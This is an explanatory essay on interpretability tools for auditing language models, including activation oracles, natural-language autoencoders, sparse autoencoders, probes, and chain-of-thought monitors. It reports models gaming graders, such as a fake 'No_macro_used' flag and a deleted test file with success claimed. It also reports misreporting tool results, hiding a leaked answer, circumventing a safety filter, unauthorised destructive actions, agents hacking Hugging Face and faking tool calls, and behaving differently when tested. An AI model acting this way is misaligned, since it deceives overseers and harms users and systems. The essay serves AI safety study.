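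When Torrielli and colleagues gave each oracle a list of the 20 possible words and compared the probabilities it assigned to them, accuracy rose for every oracle and more than doubled for some. This method also best separated right answers from wrong ones. In free text, generic words such as "secret" had been competing with the real answer. But an auditor looking for an unknown flaw has no such list. Accuracy also depended on the choice of layer. The largest Qwen oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the model and 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through.

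An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is clearly present in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026), the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words in a word game, then trained oracles on the resulting models' activations. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was worse at finding "leaf", though the researchers had expected it to be especially good at this. When the hidden word was in a model that had trained only on the word game and would still give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word did so 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model hiding the same word did so 35% of the time.

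A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to name it, so the information was still there. A plausible explanation is that the word was present in all the activations the oracle trained on but was rarely part of a correct answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it. On models that refused to give hints, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

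Verbalizers also leave out information. In one of Dingeto's artificial settings, probes could read certain facts from the activations 55–72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that some information can't be put into words. A model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

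These blind spots matter most when a model has had a flaw since early in training, because developers then have no version without the flaw to build an oracle from. But the blind spots aren't inevitable. In an auditing exercise at Anthropic, an NLA that started as a copy of the flawed model still produced explanations that pointed to the flaw.

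## What have these methods found in real models?

Anthropic has used NLAs and several older tools to audit Claude models before releasing them. These audits are harder than the experiments with secret words because nobody knows beforehand what there is to find. Verbalizers also sometimes produce made-up details, so how much we should trust a finding depends on the other evidence for it.

### Odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

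Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or some other language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to Russian in the NLA explanations before the vodka came up, and the model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". Both results suggest that the word didn't cause the switch. In the five conversations they checked, each with a switch to a different language, the explanations mentioned the new language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

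The model seemed to persistently represent the user as a non-native English speaker. This suggested that someone preparing the training data might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, which would train the model to guess a language from faint cues. The researchers later found training data that matched this description. The discovery strongly supports the explanation because the data exist regardless of what the verbalizer wrote. Retraining the model without those data would show whether they were the whole cause.

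Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then referred back to its own answer.

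Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, a bottom-up method that estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still processing the problem, and it contributed more to the answer than the feature for the tool's 92. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers took this as evidence that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The graph confirms where the answer came from but not the conclusion about intent, which assumes that the verbalizer would have mentioned an earlier plan.

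The team also traced another fault, which they call answer thrashing, to the training data. Opus 4.6 would repeatedly write a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its working kept giving 24. The explanations helped less here because the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with incorrect answers.

### An imagined grader in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes two cases from training in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader without writing that reasoning down. In one, the prompt told the model to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it defined a variable called No_macro_used, set it to True, and never used it. Explanations at the tokens for this variable described a marker meant for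 "potential checkers" and suggested that it was there "possibly to cheat detection".

In the other case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success on the five without mentioning the deletion. Explanations for about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, and some described a worry about losing marks for deleting tests.

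Anthropic looked for the same reasoning in the model's SAE features. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for graders. It trusts the explanations because so many of them agree, and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. Anthropic may be right, but the prompt for this task said that most of the reward would come from passing the tests, so the verbalizer could have picked up the idea of a grader from traces of the prompt. I find the macro case more convincing, because a variable with that name has no obvious purpose except to mislead whoever or whatever checks the script.

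Anthropic did not test in either case whether the reasoning about graders affected what the model did. The experiment with the even-number reward is the closest to such a test, but it used Opus 4.6 and an artificial prompt.

Anthropic also screened Mythos Preview's training transcripts on a large scale. It started with a list of concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find the SAE features that matched them. It then flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. A Claude-based system discarded cases in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest. In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found.

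### What drives a destructive action

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions nobody had authorised, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. To find out what made this more likely, Anthropic cut off real transcripts just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there many times while steering it with different vectors.

Steering the model with vectors for peaceful or relaxed emotions made destructive actions more common. Steering with vectors for frustration and paranoia, or with persona vectors for traits such as caution, made them less common. This is probably because the model paused to deliberate less often when steered towards calm and more often when steered towards unease. Without steering, positive emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones, which is consistent with the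 steering results.

A feature's name can be a poor guide to its effect. In one transcript, the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code and searched the memory of a running program for them. Suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced this behaviour, and the model continued the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the same feature also reduced it, because the model then called the task unsafe and refused. A developer who saw this feature active during bad behaviour couldn't tell from that alone whether it was making the behaviour more or less likely.

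### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its behavior is weak evidence of how it will act in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

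To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and generated an explanation for each token. Another model then judged whether each explanation showed awareness of being tested. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 explanations did.

The grader had to distinguish recognising a test from describing exam-like material. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an explanation that mentioned the "swebench task format" counted as recognition, while one about methodically analysing code did not. Two of the researchers labelled 186 explanations by hand, and the grader agreed with 97% of their labels.

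That agreement sounds reassuring, but counting a transcript on the strength of one explanation magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of explanations, and its errors were independent, the share of harmless transcripts with at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 0.78$$

The control transcripts from real use matter more than the 97% figure. The method flagged only two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and both were about designing evaluations. The grader's false alarm rate per explanation must therefore have been far below 3%, at least on this kind of text.

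The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Rates just above 5% mean little, because two positives out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports much higher rates of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. SWE-bench is a well-known public benchmark, so part of the 26% may reflect familiarity with its problems, which is less worrying than suspicion of a safety test.

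Nobody can check these readings against what the model "really" believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readings changed when the model's suspicion should have changed. One of their three checks compared the readings in evaluations with those in real use.

Another check used steering. The researchers built a vector from the difference between a prompt that said the model was being tested and a matching prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, the reading rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. This check is partly circular, because the verbalizer detected a representation of testing that the researchers had put into the activations. It shows that the readings respond to this representation, but not that they track what the model believes.

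For the third check, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry exam question, for example, became a casual message from someone who had made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The reading fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise. This is better evidence than steering because only the prompt changed. Still, the rewritten prompts look less like exams, so the readings might partly reflect style.

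The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected suspicion. One cause was that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, but even the explanations for tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions.

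The researchers give two reasons to prefer the NLA over the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. The question might lead the model to put together clues it hadn't considered while answering, and a deceptive model might lie.

### The same question in Mythos Preview

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied a verbalizer in each turn only at the colon after the word "Assistant", where the model often stores information about the reply it is about to write. The transcripts came from automated audits, in which another model plays the user and invents difficult situations. Anthropic first removed the scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring.

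Of the remaining turns, 83.0% showed no awareness of a test, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unstated. In about 2,700 turns from internal use of Claude Code, the rate was roughly 0.3%. Awareness was especially common in scenarios about shutting the model down or giving it a lot of autonomy when the stakes were high. The control transcripts contained few situations like these, and Anthropic acknowledges that the false alarm rate could be higher in real high-stakes conversations.

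In one example, a user of a credit union's virtual assistant asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts, then said things that hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model gently offered crisis resources, and its written reasoning treated the user as a real person, but the explanations described an AI safety test. We would need control transcripts from people in real distress to tell whether the explanations reflected the model's suspicion that it was being tested, or only a conversation of the sort that often appears in tests.

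Anthropic also built a difference-in-means probe from prompts that did or didn't describe the situation as a test. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results. Anthropic has more confidence in the transcripts that both methods flagged, including the one from the credit union. But two methods that mostly disagree will still flag some of the same transcripts by chance, so the overlap is only modest evidence. The weak correlation means at least one method is a poor measure of evaluation awareness, and it isn't clear which.

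### Suppressing the suspicion

Anthropic then tested whether suspicion was making the model behave better. It steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from three directions that represented noticing a test, being sensitive to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. As a control, it used vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to alignment, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Anthropic steered about as strongly as it could without making the model's text odd.

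Suppressing these directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests, with smaller increases in following harmful system prompts and deceiving users. None of the transcripts scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with the steering, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

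This is fairly reassuring about the behaviours that the audits covered. The control vectors make it unlikely that steering in general caused the increase. They don't rule out that the steering also weakened something related, such as the suspicion that a user means harm. That would explain why cooperation with misuse changed most, and it would mean that the experiment overstates how much the model's good behaviour depends on noticing tests. The experiment could also understate this dependence, because suppressing one direction may leave other representations of the belief that it is being tested intact.

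When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, the effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than in earlier models but still modest. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and says the model does not always put either into words.

### Auditing games

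We can't know from the audits how many problems they missed. To measure that, researchers plant a flaw in a model and have others look for it, though a planted flaw may not resemble one that arises by accident.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. The training data included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 of these errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. Three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data uncovered the hidden objective, but a fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not. The comparison doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped,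 because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model to test NLAs without this advantage. Their auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they trained both the NLA and an SAE on generic text that didn't mention the Oxford study. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models, rather than just list the model's strange habits.

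According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias in general.

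Internal access helped beyond conversation alone, but the exercise favoured the NLA in two ways. First, the researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer named individual biases but not the general idea, and an auditor facing an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the rule for winning depends on what the model knows, which is hard to prove from behaviour. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier rules had undervalued it.

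The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. It also did not help when agents could search the pretraining data, because they found the invented Oxford documents almost immediately. Adding data from later training stages made these agents do worse, because they assumed the flaw came from those stages and searched there. When agents had all the data, the NLA raised their success rate again.

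AuditBench, published in 2026, tests auditors on a wider range of flaws. It has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which the models don't disclose when asked. Its auditing agent did best with black-box tools, particularly ones that use another model to write varied prompts. Tools that read activations helped in some cases, but a tool that worked well by itself often added little once an agent had to decide when to use it and how to interpret its output. These exercises suggest that internal access is more useful for explaining a behaviour an auditor has already noticed than for finding it.

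### After an incident

When a model has done something harmful, investigators want to know whether it understood what it was doing. Anthropic has used internal evidence to address this question for Mythos Preview. In one case, the prompt told the model not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task, but its search was too broad and returned the answer anyway. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating became active, and the model submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak. It also widened its margin of error so that the answer wouldn't look suspicious. This was clear from the transcript alone, where the model wrote that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight". The internal evidence mainly helped to distinguish the apparently accidental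 leak from what the model did with the answer.

In another case, two kinds of internal evidence seemed to conflict. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, so it planned to have the user add the setting later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active as it wrote this plan, but the verbalizer's explanations described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model's getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. This is plausible, but someone who looked only at the features might have concluded that the model was knowingly deceptive.

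The main evidence in the largest incident investigation so far included no activations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists two main sources, a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought.

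The investigators learned a great deal from the agents' written reasoning. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they wrote openly about finding ways to cheat. METR concluded from this that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Some agents also falsified the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contained faked tool calls, though those METR found were small and obvious tests. The chains of thought were more useful as evidence because the agents didn't seem interested in altering them.

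Other questions are harder to settle from text. In the cases METR saw, agents that wrote about tampering with their transcripts were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Activations might show whether they were also representing human overseers without writing about them. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that its account was misleading. A lie detector that reads activations could in principle check that account, but the probes tested on lies that models were trained to tell have been too unreliable for this.

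If a developer didn't save the activations at the time, investigators can recompute them by running a saved transcript through the same model, but only if they have the model. METR could not even send prompts to the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

Anthropic also began with transcripts when it investigated its own incidents that month. It had told Claude models that they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on July 23, identified three incidents the next day and later reported a fourth. According to Anthropic, a further scan found the same four and no others as severe. The company has agreed to give METR wide-ranging access for an independent investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants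 outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. The experts could then repeat an incident under changed conditions and look for the kind of cause that explained the replies in Russian. To read activations as well, they would need access to the models' internals, not just the ability to send prompts.

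## Do they do better than taking the model apart, or than reading what it writes?

Anthropic's auditors used several tools on the same cases, so it is hard to tell which ones they needed. A fair comparison tests every method on the same task and examples.

### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods on two tasks: detecting whether a text contains a given concept, and steering a model to bring the concept into its answers. They used two layers each of Google's open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE features with automatically generated descriptions.

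The training data for each concept consisted of 72 answers that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote to include the concept, and 72 ordinary answers written by Gemma. The test set added harder cases, in which a related word appears in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard case might be a text about a bank that lends money. Each example cost less than 0.006 cents to generate, so the training data for one concept cost less than a cent.

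For the steering task, a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so a method can't do well by filling the answer with nonsense about the concept.

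The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic-regression probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen using labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
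| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering at once. In the detection column, "prompting" means having a language model read the text and rate how strongly the concept is present. In the steering column, it means putting an instruction written by a language model in front of the user's request.

Difference in means, which needs no training beyond computing two averages, detected concepts as well as any other method (AUROC 0.942), with no significant difference among the top three. The SAE scored only 0.695 when its feature was chosen by matching descriptions to the concept. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the feature that best separated the labelled training examples, it scored 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to difference in means. So the SAE usually did contain a useful feature, and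 much of the problem was the descriptions, which Wu and colleagues say are often about particular words and miss more abstract concepts. But choosing features this way requires labels, which removes the attraction of an SAE, and anyone who has labels can get a slightly higher score with difference in means.

LAT's low score means less than it seems to, because AxBench paired texts at random, whereas Zou and colleagues used matched pairs. With random pairs, about half of the differences are between texts that both contain the concept or both lack it.

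A classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, reached 0.914. These concepts are mostly visible in the wording, so a high score on AxBench is poor evidence that a method could find something the text doesn't reveal, such as a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. The data may also inflate the scores of methods that train on labels, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones. A probe could gain accuracy by learning to tell the two models' writing apart. The hard negative examples limit this advantage, since GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

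Prompting steered the larger model far better than any other method, scoring about 1.07 at both layers, compared with 0.32 and 0.16 for difference in means. Difference in means beat the SAE on about 60% of concepts. The logistic-regression probe came second at detection but close to last at steering, and Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern for their utility direction.

A developer who wants a model to talk more about bridges should just ask it to, but the AxBench result is less relevant to audits. Telling a model that it isn't being tested might make it more suspicious, whereas subtracting a direction leaves the prompt unchanged. Also, AxBench measures how well a method adds a concept, while safety work more often needs to suppress one.

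### Sparse autoencoders in practical use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view of SAEs by trying to use them. Its leader, Neel Nanda, described the work in *White-box Methods for AI Control* (Nanda, 2025), an interview published by the research group FAR.AI. The team hoped that building probes from SAE features would make them work better on data unlike their training data. According to *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), the SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The team stopped prioritizing SAEs in March 2025.

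Nanda thought the results from other groups were mixed, and that none of the practical applications that had worked was impressive enough to justify the effort the field had put into SAEs. He called the most ambitious goal, finding an SAE that recovers a model's true set of concepts, hopeless. He would still use an SAE when a project was stuck and needed new hypotheses, and he pointed to work in which SAEs reportedly gave the best results at generating hypotheses from social-science data. He also thought SAEs could be improved. Matryoshka SAEs, a variant whose development he supervised, change the pressure towards sparsity, which seemed to be causing some of the problems.

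Opinion outside the labs has moved the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that such dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks like lie detection. Features with clear names also turned out to be vague. One that researchers labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

These tests don't measure the best reason for taking a model apart, which is that it can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. AxBench gave every method the name of the concept in advance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods depend on this, and suggest using them alongside SAEs. When Claude Opus 4.6 ignored its code tool, for example, a feature for numbers ending in 91 helped show where the answer had come from, and an auditor is unlikely to have trained a probe for that beforehand. But NLAs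 can also find unexpected concepts, and they were more useful than SAEs in the auditing game with the reward-model flaw.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Disappointing results from SAEs are also weaker evidence against bottom-up work in general than they may appear. Researchers turned to SAEs because they believed that single neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be interpreted, but two results from 2026 challenge that belief.

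The first comes from two of the people who built AxBench. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features, so explaining a behaviour with neurons need not involve more parts than explaining it with SAE features. They used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so nothing is lost in reconstruction.

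Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, went much further in an essay of 15 October 2026. He studied GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of them. According to the Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so any serious doubt has to be about what counts as one meaning.

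His estimates for newer models are higher. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B in which roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A neuron's activation can go up or down from its resting value, and each of these is a pole.)

Cammarata begins his argument with the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. He thinks it detects a V shape. It also responds to foxes' faces, pool tables and V-shaped flames, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He explains most other apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron picks up related uses as it learns. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to words beginning with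 "pr", some strings of seemingly random characters, and some Bengali. The strings were encoded web addresses containing "pr" words, and the Bengali text fitted the same pattern in translation.

Nanda replied that the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The definition matters for the "do it yourself" neuron, because its history explains how its uses are connected, but someone who knew only that it detects "iy" would not predict that it responds to "do it yourself".

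A clever enough person, or a language model helping one, might find a theme in any list. To test for this with a control like Hewitt and Liang's, researchers could mix the top examples from two unrelated neurons, present them as one neuron, and count how often the explainer still finds a single meaning. If that happened often, the 70% would mean little. The dobermann and the snail are better evidence, because they show that the V-shape explanation also predicts what the neuron will ignore. thezvi adds that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, and Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary. His technical companion paper had not appeared when the dispute began.

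Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, so a dictionary of single neurons leaves nearly all of their joint uses unexamined. Gaps in the dictionary matter too. If it leaves out 2–4% of the neurons in a model with a million, nobody understands 20,000 to 40,000 of them, and frontier models have millions of neurons.

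Cammarata also argues against starting from a concept such as deception. He thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than just the part we care about, because each neuron that researchers explain narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. "Deception" may be a crude label for many smaller mechanisms that researchers would have to find first. Deception probes transfer poorly from one kind of lie to another, as we would expect if he is right, but there are other possible explanations, such as the probes having learned the style of their training data. Researchers could test his view by checking whether a lie detector built from a map of neurons transfers better from role-played lies to sandbagging than a probe trained only on the role-play.

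### Having another model read the text

Before doing any of this, a developer could have a second language model read what the first one wrote. In AxBench, this approach got an AUROC of 0.929, close to the scores of the best internal methods.

It did worse when the concept was rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1% contained it, and scored the methods with F1. F1 combines the share of texts a method flags that do contain the concept with the share of texts containing the concept that it flags, and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the results for layer 20 of the larger model.

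| Method | Half of texts positive | About 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.921 | 0.750 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.888 | 0.478 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.702 | 0.239 |

The reader's drop may come partly from its coarse scale. It could give only a score of 0, 1 or 2, which leaves few possible thresholds, whereas a dot product can take any value. A reader that gave a score out of 100 might have had a smaller drop.

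AxBench tests for the subject of a text, whereas a safety monitor needs to recognise misconduct. The sabotage tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues are closer to that task. Their probes ranked steps only slightly better than the best monitors did, though the gap may be wider when false alarms have to be rare. Those monitors did not read the agent's reasoning, so the tests may understate how well a monitor could do with a full transcript.

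Nanda defended reading the chain of thought even though models sometimes leave things out of it. A model can do only so much in one forward pass, so monitoring should work best when the model attempts something near the limit of its abilities and later steps need earlier results. It should work worst on easy misconduct, such as a simple lie, because the model can do that without writing out any reasoning.

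He expected chain-of-thought monitoring to fail eventually, because a model doesn't have to be very capable to infer that people may read its plans. Training data that discuss the technique could make this more likely. He was unsure whether reading a chain of thought is more like reading someone's mind or reading a secret plotter's notes.

The difference in compute depends on which internal method a developer uses. A probe like Google DeepMind's takes almost no compute compared with a second model. An NLA takes much more. The 50 explanations that Anthropic generated for each transcript to measure evaluation awareness would come to about 25,000 tokens, while a monitor that reads the same transcript has to write only a verdict.

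How much a developer gains from using both a probe and a reader depends on whether they make different mistakes. On harmful requests disguised as stories, Google DeepMind's probe missed 42.46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. If a system raised an alarm whenever either one did, and their mistakes were independent, it would miss 0.4246 × 0.2065, or about 9%. If the probe also missed every request that Flash missed, the system would still miss 20.65%, and the probe would add only false alarms.

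Some evidence suggests that the mistakes differ. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the NLA and the model's written reasoning each revealed suspicions of being tested that the other did not. Combining Google DeepMind's probe with Flash gave a small gain, but this is weaker evidence because the error bars overlap.

None of these comparisons shows that internal methods are safer by default. Nanda warned against choosing one because it feels more robust, since researchers can test robustness by checking whether the method does better than its rivals on new kinds of data. He liked the auditing game in which only the team without access to the model's internals failed, but said that researchers had spent a year improving SAEs and had made no such effort with black-box debugging. When asked for a five-second answer on whether the simplest possible probe would be good enough, he said "60% yes".

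### What researchers should work on

Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field to put much less into bottom-up work. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he is arguing for his own approach. Their main argument is that a language model is a complex system, like the weather, and meteorologists don't forecast rain by following each molecule. They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be a billion times smaller than the model.

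Hendrycks and Hiscott list interpretability methods that caused excitement and later disappointed. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern until researchers tried a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and their account held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

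The compression argument counts at least as strongly against top-down methods. An honesty direction is a few thousand numbers, a far shorter summary than any circuit diagram, and it also fails on unusual cases. Kumar's deception probes broke down when the models changed their writing style, much as happened with the BERT neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in May 2025 that the returns from mechanistic interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent", but Anthropic has since used SAE features and an attribution graph in its audits. Those tools mostly supported conclusions that other evidence had already suggested, which is a modest return on a large investment.

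The two sides also want different things from interpretability. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that looking inside models could let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. He compares the goal to an MRI scan. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an MRI shows which regions of a brain are active without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron, so the comparison suits top-down work better. This is a fair point about the metaphor, but blocking *all* jailbreaks requires a nearly complete account of the model, which a method that finds only the concepts somebody looked for can't provide. Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, has acknowledged that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

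Google DeepMind's team has tried to avoid choosing between the two approaches. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith, Nanda and others on the team published in December 2025, describes their move away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team now tries to solve problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, picks those where it has an advantage over other researchers, and measures its progress empirically. Nanda advises starting with the crudest method that might work, such as prompting the model, and trying something more elaborate only after that fails. When he gave this advice, prompting had just solved the last two problems his team had attempted.

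A team following this policy would use SAEs or neurons as readily as probes if they did better. The policy's weakness is that measuring progress requires a problem with a known answer, or at least a way to score attempts. Searches for dangers that nobody has thought of are hard to score, so the team may neglect such searches.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason for the change is that models increasingly reason without writing it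 down. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Both teams were responding to what they needed soon, so their decisions don't prove that models can't be taken apart. A research programme can be too slow to help without being wrong. In 2025, Nanda thought that patient scientific work might well pay off, but said he would find it much less promising if he thought artificial general intelligence was more than 50% likely within two years, which he didn't at the time.

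## Why is it hard to confirm that a method would catch a dangerous model?

The obvious way to test a lie detector is to run it on known lies and honest statements and count its mistakes. But nobody has a good collection of known examples of the kind of deception that worries people most. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, call this the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception.

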